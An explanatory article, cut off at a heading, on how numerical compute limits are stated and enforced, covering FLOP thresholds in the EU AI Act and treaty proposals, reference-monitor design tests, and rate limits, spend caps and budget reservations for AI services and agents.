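# Which numerical compute limits can be enforced by hardware and which by software

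## Stating a compute limit and whom it binds

A compute limit is a ceiling on how much computation, or "compute", someone may carry out. It can be stated in arithmetic operations, operations per second, hours of chip time, units of text, requests or money. Most such limits are long-standing and routine. Universities ration time on shared machines, cloud companies cap how many processors a new customer may rent, and firms that sell access to language models turn away customers who send too many requests in a minute. Since 2023, lawmakers and researchers have also taken up compute limits as a way to regulate advanced AI. Training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips, so a regulator can write a number of operations into a rule before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

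The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measure total work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure speed. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that is a common reference point, peaks at about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP/s.

Whether a compute limit holds depends on the hardware or software that enforces it and on who has access to it. The operator is the party that runs the computation and that the limit should bind. The enforcer is the party that sets the limit and wants it kept. They are sometimes the same people, as when a research team caps its own cloud bill so that a forgotten job does not run all weekend. Enforcement is harder when they are different people and the operator wants to exceed the limit.

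### The four parts of a limit

A firm that sells access to a language model might allow each customer 1,000 requests a minute. The number is 1,000. The counter is a running tally for each account, often a "token bucket", which is a balance that refills at a steady rate. The gate is the code that rejects the 1,001st request in a minute. Someone at the firm has the authority to change the number.

A compute limit can fail at any of these four parts. Without a gate, nothing stops an operator from exceeding the number. A counter can run late, so that the operator has already passed the limit when the gate closes. This excess is the overshoot. A counter can also add up the wrong thing. If it keeps one total per account, a customer with two accounts gets twice the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the same problem at a larger scale: a customer refused by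 one cloud provider can split the work among several providers or countries, and no single provider has a record of the total.

People tend to overlook the authority to change a compute limit, perhaps because it seems like an administrative detail. An operator who can raise the limit doesn't need to bypass the mechanism that enforces it.

### Three tests for the gate

Computer security has had a good way of judging gates since 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Existing defences kept outsiders out but did little to stop authorised users from attacking the system from within. A panel of specialists took up the problem. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed a "reference monitor" that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or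 a device against a list of what the program's user may do.

The panel required any mechanism that does this job to be tamper-proof, to always run, and to be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

Anderson gives a reason for each. If someone can tamper with the check, its results mean nothing. If some programs are exempt from the check, they become part of the security machinery and need the same protection and scrutiny as the check itself. If the mechanism is too big to examine, nobody can know that it works in every case, so there are no grounds for certifying it.

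The report applies the tests to the Honeywell 635 and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of gate. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the gate did not always run. If the operating system itself is counted as the gate, it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too many to test completely. It was not tamperproof either, since testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson thought every other commercial system of the day was open to similar criticism. The objection about size still applies to Linux, which now has tens of millions of lines of code.

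A compute gate only compares a tally with a number, but in one respect it is harder to build than Anderson's 1972 monitor. That monitor could check each attempt separately, whereas a limit on total use requires a record of all earlier use. The counter that keeps this record must therefore pass the same tests as the gate. Otherwise, an operator could reset the tally to zero or restore last week's copy and get a new allowance, even if the gate works perfectly.

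The authority to change the limit also belongs inside the protected area. In the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) expects a system's secure core to include the administrative programs that maintain users' permissions, because those permissions would change often. Anderson adds that nobody can vouch for a mechanism that someone can alter "either programatically or manually", so editing a settings file counts as tampering.

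A weak limit can still be useful. Anderson observed that the controls in commercial systems of the time were there "to contain accidents or errors", since their designers had never considered a hostile user. Many compute limits serve the same purpose. A limit that a team can remove is fine for capping its own spending, but it is a mistake to offer that limit to an outsider as a guarantee.

### Where the operator stands

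Suppose the firm with the 1,000-request limit also licenses its model to a hospital, which runs it on servers in its own basement. The firm ships the same rate limiter with the model.

The firm's ordinary customers can only send text over the internet and receive an answer or a refusal, so they cannot reach the file that sets the limit at 1,000. The hospital's administrator can change that number to a million and restart the program, or bypass the limiter by sending requests straight to the model. The limit may still bind the hospital's doctors, who have no access to the file. The same code that binds the firm's customers does not bind the hospital itself, because the hospital has root access, which is full administrative control of the machine's software.

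The customer of a remote service is therefore the easiest operator to bind. Anderson's panel reasoned that a user who can only type queries has few of the tools needed to attack a machine, whereas one who can write arbitrary programs on it has nearly all of them. The second volume adds that a query user can still probe for flaws with malformed commands and nonsense parameters, so Anderson considers the threat reduced but not eliminated. The panel thought such a query system was feasible on the machines of 1972, provided that everyone who built and maintained it was trustworthy, since any of them could leave a hidden way in. A limit on customers likewise depends on the provider's staff being trustworthy.

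A cloud tenant has more control, usually including root access, but only inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the provider's software runs on the real one. The panel's 1972 list already included this arrangement, described as a control program that shares out the hardware and lets each user run an operating system of their choice. The tenant can delete any limit inside the virtual machine. The provider can also set limits outside it, on how many processors the tenant gets or for how long, and the tenant can't remove those without finding a flaw in the provider's software.

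The administrator of an owned machine starts out with supervisory control. The attacker in Anderson's second volume has to find a design flaw to get that control, and can then add to the operating system or temporarily replace parts of it. No limit in ordinary software can bind this administrator, however well it is written. A limit in the chip's firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware) or in the silicon itself might.

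An owner with physical access and laboratory skill can attack those as well, by opening the case, rewriting a memory chip or disturbing the power supply at the right moment. The 1972 tests offer little help here because Anderson assumes adequate physical security and leaves it out of the reference monitor concept. The Air Force could reasonably assume a guarded room for its own computers, but that assumption is strange when the party to be bound owns the room. Ansari divides such adversaries into commercial firms, well-funded groups outside government, and states, and argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, so that an inspector can find traces of interference, rather than absolutely tamper-proof.

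One organisation can hold several of these positions at once. An AI company may own one cluster, rent another and buy access to a competitor's model through a web interface. A limit such as "the company may use no more than 10^24 FLOP a year" would involve a different kind of operator in each case.

### Speed or total, and in what unit

An enforcer can limit computing speed by counting the chips or slowing each one down, without keeping a running total. But a speed limit doesn't cap total computation unless time is limited too. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s, working at 40% of that peak, performs 10^25 FLOP in just under three days. A cluster a thousand times slower needs about eight years. A limit on total computation applies to both clusters, but it requires a counter that stays trustworthy for as long as the limit is in force.

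Neither kind of FLOP figure describes a machine completely. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out that memory speed can keep a chip well below its theoretical peak, and that large training runs depend on the links between chips. They still prefer plain FLOP figures as the trigger because the other measures are complicated and vary from system to system. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 combined computing speed with networking speed, setting reporting duties for clusters above both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

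Outside treaties and laws, enforcers mostly count something other than FLOP, because something else is already on the meter.

| Unit | What the counter reads | What it leaves uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Arithmetic operations | Memory speed, links between chips, the precision of each operation |
| Chip-hours | Time during which someone holds a chip | How fast the chip is and how busy |
| Tokens | Pieces of text, about three-quarters of an English word each | The size of the model, and so the work behind each token |
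| Requests | Calls to a service | The length of each call |
| Dollars | Charges at today's prices | Price changes, and work on hardware the operator already owns |

One practical advantage of chip-hours is that cloud companies already record them for billing, as Ansari notes. Tokens and dollars suit the seller of a service, who sets the prices and knows which model ran, but they work poorly in a treaty because the compute behind each token depends on the model's size. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes roughly two operations per parameter per token. Running a million tokens through a model with a billion parameters therefore takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and a model a hundred times larger takes a hundred times as much. None of the units in the table accounts for an operator who fine-tunes someone else's trained model, distils a large model into a small one by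 training on its output, or finds an algorithm that needs fewer operations for the same result.

That last gap raises the question of why anyone regulates by FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives four reasons. Training compute has tracked what models can do, developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders have some chance of checking it, and it singles out the developers with the most money. The study also finds that the size of the main training run is becoming a weaker guide to ability, because newer models also gain ability from computation at the time of use and from training data that other models generate. It still defends the measure on the grounds that every alternative does worse on the same four criteria.

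Even with the unit settled, someone has to decide which operations count toward the total. EU law counts "cumulative" training compute, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces the law's explanatory text, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities to include. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, a developer that generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten must count the compute used for all 100. The guidelines exclude safety evaluations, exploratory experiments that only inform the researchers, training the parent model in distillation, training auxiliary models that score another model's answers, and recalculating intermediate results to save memory.

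A counter built into a chip could not follow these rules, because it could not distinguish a multiplication in a safety test from any other. Its total would therefore normally be larger than the one the law defines. An enforcer who wants hardware to do the counting has to either write a simpler definition or trust the operator to label each job.

### From FLOP to chip-days

The European Commission's guidelines give the formula that connects a FLOP figure to things an inspector can see:

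C = N × L × H × U

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieve.

At 40% utilisation, an H100 chip capable of 10^15 FLOP/s does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Reaching a limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore take 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, which is about 694,000 chip-hours or 29,000 chip-days. That is 29 days for a thousand chips, or just under three days for ten thousand.

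At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $1.4 million, and at $4 it costs twice that. The amount of text it can process depends on the model's size. Under the guidelines, training a dense language model takes about 6 × P × D FLOP, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model of 70 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens.

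The formula's weak point is U, the utilisation rate. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which would reduce 29,000 chip-days to about 23,000. That difference hardly matters for an estimate, but it matters for a ceiling, because converting 10^24 FLOP into a limit of 29,000 chip-days gives the operator a reason to run the chips harder. At 60% utilisation, the same chip-days yield 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. To guarantee that no operator exceeds the limit, the enforcer must assume 100% utilisation and allow only about 11,600 chip-days. An ordinary operator at 40% will then get less than half of the FLOP that the rule nominally permits.

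The peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s is for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, and an H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. The Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so a developer who trains in 8-bit can reach the FLOP limit in half the time. The safe figure in chip-days therefore drops by half again, to about 5,800.

### Legal thresholds and true ceilings

The best-known compute number in law is the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times the figure in the example above and would take 10,000 H100s 29 days. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts the model in the class that poses "systemic risk". The number is not a ceiling, so a company that trains a model with ten times as much compute breaks no rule by doing so.

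According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company whose model reaches the training compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the machines it runs on. The company may argue in its notification that the model is less capable than would be expected from its training compute, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also put a model in the class subject to these duties when its training compute stayed below the threshold.

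The same scheme sets two lower thresholds. A model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Of the four parts, the Act has a number and an authority to change it, the European Commission, which can amend the threshold by delegated act (a kind of secondary legislation). The counter is the developer's own estimate, which the Commission accepts if it is accurate to within 30%. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25. The Act has no gate and relies instead on the threat of a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement began on 2 August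 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. Ansari looked at the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that companies report.

Limits on training compute that nobody may exceed exist only in proposals. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements on AI. Four of the proposals give numerical thresholds: the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Koopmanschap and Barten call a threshold "strict" if the proposal prohibits everything above it, and "regulated" if exceeding it requires a licence or brings monitoring.

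| Threshold | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, total training | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Strict, post-training | – | 10^23 FLOP | – | – |
| Strict, speed | – | – | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Regulated, total training | – | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Regulated, speed | – | 16 H100 chips | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

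(Post-training is further training of a model after the main run. Miotti and colleagues would also license it, but their trigger is a change that makes the model more capable, with no FLOP figure attached.)

The strict totals differ by a factor of a thousand. Under the worked example's assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach the lowest in a month, while 100,000 would take more than nine months to reach the highest. The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less strict than the table suggests. Their paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite and that would "trigger higher scrutiny" if crossed. The hard stop they describe is a mechanism, a tamper-proof cap in the hardware, and they concede that such hardware is not ready to deploy.

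Speed limits can also help enforce limits on total compute. At 40% utilisation, a cluster held to Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 FLOP/s would take about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Their speed limit would therefore be almost enough to enforce the total limit by itself, as long as nobody joined two clusters together. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, and a cluster at that limit would reach the same total in under ten months, so Aguirre's scheme needs a working counter much sooner.

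Scher and colleagues set the lowest threshold, at 16 H100s, a small cluster that a university department might own. Running continuously at 40% utilization, it would pass their 10^22 FLOP mark for regulated training in 18 days and reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in about five years. The threshold is low so that monitoring starts long before anyone is close to the ban.

Whoever has the authority to change these numbers will face pressure both to raise and to lower them. Erben and colleagues want thresholds to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models. The compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, so such a threshold has to rise, and Ansari reports that they recommended moving the EU's to 10^26. Koopmanschap and Barten base the limit on danger instead of rank. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous ability, so a ceiling meant to prevent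 that ability has to come down. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest running a broad set of capability tests and adjusting the threshold whenever a model matches an earlier result with less compute. An enforcer can make such a change quickly if the number is in a regulation or on the enforcer's own server. If the number is in chips that operators already own, the enforcer needs a way to change it remotely, and that channel has to pass Anderson's tests, as the gate does.

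## Setting rate limits and spend caps on an AI service

Companies that sell access to language models enforce usage limits on their own servers, where customers cannot change them. Customers reach the models through an API, an interface that lets their programs send text and receive answers. The provider can cap how fast a customer uses the API, in requests or tokens per minute, and how much the customer spends each month. Many customers also set their own limits to keep a faulty program or careless employee from running up a large bill.

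### How a token bucket limits speed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, enforces its rate limits with a token bucket, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. The "tokens" in the bucket are units of permission. A limit on requests uses one unit per request, and a limit on text uses one unit per token of text. The algorithm has two settings, a capacity b and a refill rate r:

1. The bucket starts full, with b units in it.
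2. It gains r units per second until it is full again.
3. Each request takes out as many units as it uses.
4. If too few units remain, the service refuses the request and the customer has to try again later.

Take any period of length T. The bucket held at most b units at the start, and at most rT units flowed in during the period, so

use in T ≤ b + rT

If b is one minute's allowance, a customer who has been idle can use up to twice the nominal rate in the first minute. A smaller b tightens the limit over short periods. Anthropic notes that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second.

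Over a day, the burst hardly matters, but rT becomes large. On the lowest of Anthropic's three standard tiers, a customer can generate 100,000 output tokens a minute with Claude Fable 5.2, which is 144 million tokens a day, or roughly 108 million words. The highest standard tier allows eight times as much. Most models also have separate limits, so a customer on the lowest tier who used every listed model at full rate could generate 3.4 million output tokens a minute, or about 4.9 billion a day.

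If the model were dense and had 100 billion parameters, generating its daily total of 144 million tokens would take about 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP, slightly less than one H100 performs in a day at 40% utilisation.

When a customer sends the same long instructions repeatedly, the service can store them in processed form, in a cache, and skip most of the work the next time. Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache toward its input limits. If the limit is L tokens a minute and a share h of the input comes from the cache (the hit rate), the customer can send L / (1 − h) tokens a minute. In Anthropic's own example, a customer with a 2-million limit and an 80% hit rate can send 10 million tokens a minute. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports a best hit rate of 96% for coding agents at the payments company PayPal, which would allow 50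 million under the same limit. Excluding cached tokens makes sense for a provider managing its capacity, but it means the limit doesn't cap the total input, which is 5 times the limit in the first example and 25 times in the second.

Anthropic also limits how quickly use can grow. In any minute, a customer can exceed its recent peak by one step, up to the ordinary rate limit. The allowance shrinks again after a period of low use, so someone who steals the key to a little-used account can't run at the full rate straight away.

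The inequality above assumes that the bucket never goes below zero. That is easy to arrange for requests but harder for output tokens, because the length of a response isn't known when the request arrives. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several companies through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, one Bedrock interface stops generating partway through a response once the customer's output quota runs out.

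### What a spend cap counts and when it closes

A customer drawing 100,000 output tokens a minute uses 144 million a day, which cost $3,600 at an assumed price of $25 per million. A forgotten program running at that rate could stay within the rate limit and still run up a bill of more than $100,000 in a month. A spend cap limits the total. Anthropic's lowest standard tier has a cap of $500 a month, which the same program would reach in 3 hours and 20 minutes.

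Alerts are easy to confuse with caps because providers often put both on the same settings page. An alert counts usage against a set number but doesn't block requests. Under OpenAI's *Spend limits*, an alert sends a notification and traffic continues, while a "hard" limit makes the API refuse further requests.

AWS Budgets, the cost-tracking tool for Amazon's cloud, is mainly an alert system. AWS updates the figures up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass the threshold before it sends a notice. At $2.50 a minute, spending over a 12-hour gap comes to $1,800. In its best-practices advice, AWS commits only to refreshing the underlying billing data at least once a day. A customer can attach an action to a budget, such as shutting down a rented machine. But AWS cautions that if the machine belongs to a group that automatically maintains a set size,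 the group will restart or replace it unless a second action removes the group's permissions.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer caps that do stop requests. The middle column of the table follows Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*.

| | OpenAI | Google Cloud | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An organisation or one of its projects | One service in one project | An organisation or one of its workspaces |
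| What it counts | Tracked spend in the month | For some services, estimated charges at list price, before discounts and credits | Cost of API use in the month |
| When the gate closes | Shortly after tracked spend reaches the cap | Some time after charges pass the cap | When recorded use reaches the cap |
| Requests in flight | A small amount of extra use can pass | They finish, and the customer pays | No stated rule |
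| Who can lift it | The customer's administrators | The customer's billing or project administrators | The customer for its own cap, Anthropic for the tier's cap |
| Reset | Next monthly cycle | Start of the next month | 00:00 UTC on the first of the month |

Google Cloud applies the cap to estimated costs because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear. A customer with a large discount will therefore reach the cap before actually spending that amount. The cap blocks new requests to the service but does not stop charges for storage or machines that the customer has already set up.

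Anderson's point about the authority to change a limit applies to these caps. They restrict the customer's programs and most of its staff, but the customer can still remove them. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* documents a command that deletes the organisation's cap when sent with an administrator's key. At Google Cloud, once someone lifts a cap, it will not trigger again that month unless someone also raises the amount. Moving a project to a different billing account also lifts an active cap.

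A cap that the provider assigns does bind the customer, who can only ask for a higher one. Google, like Anthropic, assigns caps by tier. Google's *Billing* lists monthly caps for the Gemini API of $250 on the first paid tier, $2,000 on the second and $20,000 or more on the third. Caps tend to rise with use. Google automatically moves a customer to the second tier once payments total $100 and three days have passed since the first payment. OpenAI also promotes customers as their spending grows, according to its *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*. Anthropic's customers on custom terms have no monthly cap.

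Prepaid credit is meant to limit a customer's spending to what it has already paid. Google stops every key on the account when the balance reaches zero, but its billing system takes time to react, so the balance can go negative. Google then deducts the debt from the next purchase. A customer who turns on automatic reloading also needs to limit the monthly reloads, or the balance will refill for as long as the card works.

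### How far spending can pass the cap

Google Cloud advises customers to set a cap slightly below their true limit. The right margin follows from what the counter misses.

Just before the gate closes, the counter shows less than the cap. It leaves out requests that have finished but have not yet reached the record. If the record runs at most d minutes late and the customer spends s dollars a minute, those requests cost at most s × d. The counter also leaves out requests that are still running. If there are N of them and none can cost more than c, they add at most N × c. So

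overshoot ≤ N × c + s × d

Suppose a company runs 200 requests at once, each of which can produce up to 128,000 output tokens. At $25 per million output tokens, one request costs at most $3.20 and all 200 cost at most $640, before input costs. If each request also has 100,000 input tokens at $5 per million, the input adds $100 in total.

Reporting delay adds to the possible overshoot. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* states that the delay for project caps is about ten minutes and that users are responsible for what they spend in that time. At $10 a minute, the delay adds another $100, bringing the possible overshoot to $840. To keep its bill within $5,000, the company should set the cap at $4,160.

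The formula gives a bound only if each term has its own limit. A customer can limit c by setting a maximum response length, and N by restricting how many requests its software sends at once. A rate limit caps s. On Anthropic's lowest tier, output from Fable 5.2 costs about $2.50 a minute at the assumed price, so a ten-minute delay would cost about $25. Google lists batch jobs and agent sessions as tasks that may exceed a project cap. These are requests with a very large c, which is one reason agents also need session budgets.

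### Reserving the cost in advance

Part of the overshoot comes from the delay between checking a request against the cap and recording its cost. Suppose the cap is $100 and a customer has spent $99. Ten requests arrive together, and each will cost $3. The gate lets them all through because it checks each one against the recorded $99, and the customer ends up owing $129. The delay can last for minutes because the provider learns the cost of a request only after the model has answered.

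Software that checks a spending cap before each request but adds the cost afterward can exceed the cap when requests overlap, even if it adds every cost correctly. *Budget enforcement middleware*, the documentation for liter-llm, a library that sends requests to language models, describes a "hard" enforcement mode with this flaw. The library adds each cost to the total in a single uninterruptible step, so no cost is lost. But it does this after the response, and the documentation describes hard enforcement as only "best-effort" when many requests run at the same time.

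The remedy is to set money aside before sending the request:

1. Calculate the most the request could cost, from its input and the maximum length of the response.
2. In one uninterruptible step, check that this maximum fits under the cap together with everything already spent or reserved, and reserve it.
3. Send the request.
4. When the bill arrives, record the actual cost and release the rest of the reservation.

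With $99 spent and a maximum of $3 per request, the gate now rejects all ten. With $90 spent, it admits three and rejects the other seven until some of the reserved money is released. As long as no request costs more than its reservation, spending can't exceed the cap, because the gate keeps the total of spent and reserved money within it.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested the race on AI agents that shared a budget. An unprotected counter overspent in all 30 runs. A counter with a lock, which makes other requests wait while one checks and reserves budget, did not overspend in any of 30 runs. Two other designs also avoided overspending. Khan traced 11 public reports of budget failures to the same kind of race.

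Returning reserved money when a request times out can also break a spend cap, because the request may still go through. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which programs A and B share a budget of two payments. B makes one payment. A sends another, but the reply is lost, so the controller assumes the payment failed and returns the unit to the budget, and B spends it. A's original payment then goes through, making three payments on a budget of two. Zhu and Wang's design keeps the reservation in force until there is authenticated proof of what happened, however long that takes. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running AI agents, charges the full reserved maximum when the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement.

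Reservations tie up money. In the earlier example, 200 requests need $640 free before they can all run, but if the typical answer is only 2,000 tokens long, their output will cost $10. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. Counting tokens exactly before each call brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call. Khan also warns that some reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before answering, can generate billable hidden tokens beyond the stated maximum. If so, the cost can exceed the reservation, and the guarantee fails.

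Bedrock applies reservations to rate limits. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, the service deducts the input plus the maximum output at the start and returns what the customer doesn't use. In one example, a request has 4,000 tokens of countable input and a maximum output of 32,000, so Bedrock reserves 36,000. The answer is 1,000 tokens long, and each output token of that model counts five times in the final tally, so the final deduction is 9,000. Because the reservation counts each output token only once, a long enough answer could exceed it.

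However, the reservation counts each output token only once. When the customer in AWS's second example lowers the maximum output to 1,250 tokens, Bedrock reserves 5,250 tokens but later deducts 9,000. This matters little for a tokens-per-minute limit, because the quota soon refills, but a spend cap with the same mismatch could be exceeded.

### When the spending record is unavailable

A gate that depends on a database needs a rule for when the database is down. It can let requests through, which engineers call failing open, or refuse them, which they call failing closed.

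Anthropic's Claude apps gateway, a relay that a company runs between its developers and the model provider, offers both rate limits and spend caps. By default all requests go out under one shared account, so the provider's bill doesn't show who spent what, and the gateway keeps a tally for each developer. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a request comes in, the gateway looks up the developer's caps and spending so far in a database. It refuses the request if the developer is over any cap, and otherwise forwards it. After the response, it adds the estimated cost to the developer's daily, weekly and monthly totals. Because it doesn't reserve money for requests in progress, simultaneous requests can still push spending over a cap.

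If the database does not answer within two seconds, the gateway by default fails open, meaning it forwards the request and logs a warning. An administrator can change one setting to make it fail closed and refuse the request instead. Anthropic argues for failing open because a database fault should not stop everyone's work. It says that failing closed "guarantees no unmetered spend", which seems slightly too strong. The gateway counts usage after the response, and Anthropic designed it so that a counting failure can't break a response. A request already running when the database went down might therefore go uncounted.

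Whether a cap should fail open, letting requests through when the usage database is unavailable, depends on the cap's purpose. A team that wants to catch runaway programs may accept a few unmetered hours. But if the cap is meant to stop someone who wants to exceed it, failing open gives that person a reason to overload or disconnect the database.

A service can fail closed and still be reliable. PayPal's gateway rejects a request if it can't evaluate a spending rule that is in force. Sasidharan and colleagues report that the gateway has 99.999% availability while serving more than 12,000 developers and handling about 200 billion tokens a day. PayPal introduces new limits in a "shadow mode", in which the gateway logs the requests it would have blocked but lets them through, so that a badly written rule does not cut off the whole company. The gateway is still open to the race because it records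 spending only at the end of each response.

A spend cap can be set but never enforced. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, an administrator can set a budget for the whole LiteLLM gateway even when it runs without a database. The software then logs one warning at startup and keeps serving requests past the limit, because it has no spending total to check against the budget.

Even with a working database, the counter has to charge the right amount to the right person. The Claude apps gateway prices models it doesn't recognise at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so their use is never free. If a developer breaks off a response, the gateway charges them for the text they have already received. Its organisation-wide cap sets a default limit for each developer and is easily mistaken for a shared pool. With a cap of $500 a month, 100 developers can spend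 a total of $50,000 a month.

Cloudflare (2026) introduced dollar limits on its gateway that can apply to a user, team or application. The gateway relies on the labels that the customer's application attaches to each request, so a mislabelled request counts against someone else's budget. Cloudflare was testing a version that takes the user's identity from the company's login system instead. Customers can also have the gateway send requests over the limit to a cheaper model, which lets people keep working but means the cap no longer limits total spending.

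### Overruns that customers have reported

Customers' posts on support forums suggest that spending sometimes far exceeds a cap. These posts usually give only one side of the story, and they can't show how often caps fail.

David (2026), in *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, reports setting a monthly limit of €600 on a Gemini project. On 30 and 31 May 2026, the charges reached €1,006.55. The post describes a sudden spike of €409.29 on those two days, so the project had probably spent about €597 when the spike began, and nearly all of the spike exceeded the limit. A ten-minute delay would explain the €406.55 excess only if spending ran at about €40 a minute. That is possible if a thief was using the key, as the title implies. Otherwise, the cap took much longer than ten minutes to take effect. The post also mentions other users' complaints about bills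 of $2,200, $4,368 and about $6,000.

A spend cap can also block requests before the customer has reached it. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini customer reports that Google's service refused requests for about 15 hours, although the spending page showed only ¥9,089. The refusals continued from 31 August into 1 September, when a monthly cap should have reset. False refusals can take a working product offline, so the provider has reason to avoid them as well as overspending.

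### How long a cap lasts

OpenAI's spend caps have changed meaning. When OpenAI introduced projects in 2024, it said on its settings page that it would reject requests above a project's monthly limit. The programmer and blogger Willison quoted that text in *Managing your work in the API platform with Projects* and was pleased that a public demo could no longer bankrupt its owner.

Later posts on OpenAI's forum, however, describe spending limits that don't stop requests. In *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, a customer complains that the organisation's cap had become an alert without notice. In *Project limits not being respected*, another customer set a $1 limit on a test project, received a warning email and could still spend past the limit. According to that customer, OpenAI's support staff then confirmed that project limits only sent notifications and that the documentation was wrong.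 A third post, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, reproduces the replacement wording, which describes "soft spending thresholds" above which requests continue.

OpenAI's *Changelog* has an entry for 22 July 2026 that reads "Added hard spend limits for organizations and projects". The entry doesn't describe the limits as restored, and the entries for February to July record no earlier withdrawal. The evidence that OpenAI had dropped an earlier version comes from customers' forum posts, which are undated and so don't establish that the withdrawal happened in 2026. Customers were also unsure what the earlier settings did. A participant in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* doubted that anyone should rely on the settings as hard caps, but allowed that they might have stopped projects before.

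A provider's cap therefore guarantees that one account's charges stay below the cap plus the overshoot, as long as the provider keeps enforcing the cap and nobody authorized to lift it does so. The guarantee is useful against customers because they can't access the counter that records their spending. But it covers only one account at a time, and Google's project caps have a further gap, because moving a project to another billing account resets its recorded spending to zero. The cap also doesn't limit the provider, which owns the machines and can run its models without billing itself.

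## Giving an AI agent a token or money budget

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as a web search or a command, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then outputs the next action. One instruction from a person can set off hundreds of paid requests, and nobody knows the number in advance. A monthly cap on the account limits total spending, but one runaway task can still use up the money meant for other tasks. An agent budget therefore applies to a single task or session.

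Agents also use far more text than chatbots do. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, describes research in which agentic coding consumed about 1,000 times as many tokens as chatting about code, mostly as input. Input dominates because the program resends the whole conversation with every request. If each step adds k tokens to the conversation, then after N requests the program has sent roughly

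k × N² / 2

tokens. At 5,000 tokens a step, that is 1 million tokens after 20 steps and 4 million after 40. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper, but a task that takes twice as many steps can still cost much more than twice as much.

Three kinds of budget are in common use, and they differ mainly in what stops the agent.

| | Advisory budget | Per-response cap | Enforced budget |
|---|---|---|---|
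| What stops the agent | The model itself, if it follows the number | The provider's server, partway through a response | Software outside the model, between steps |
| What it covers | One task, over many requests | One response | One session or run |
| What it leaves open | Use beyond the number | The number of requests | The step that crosses the line, and any new sessions |

### A countdown for the model

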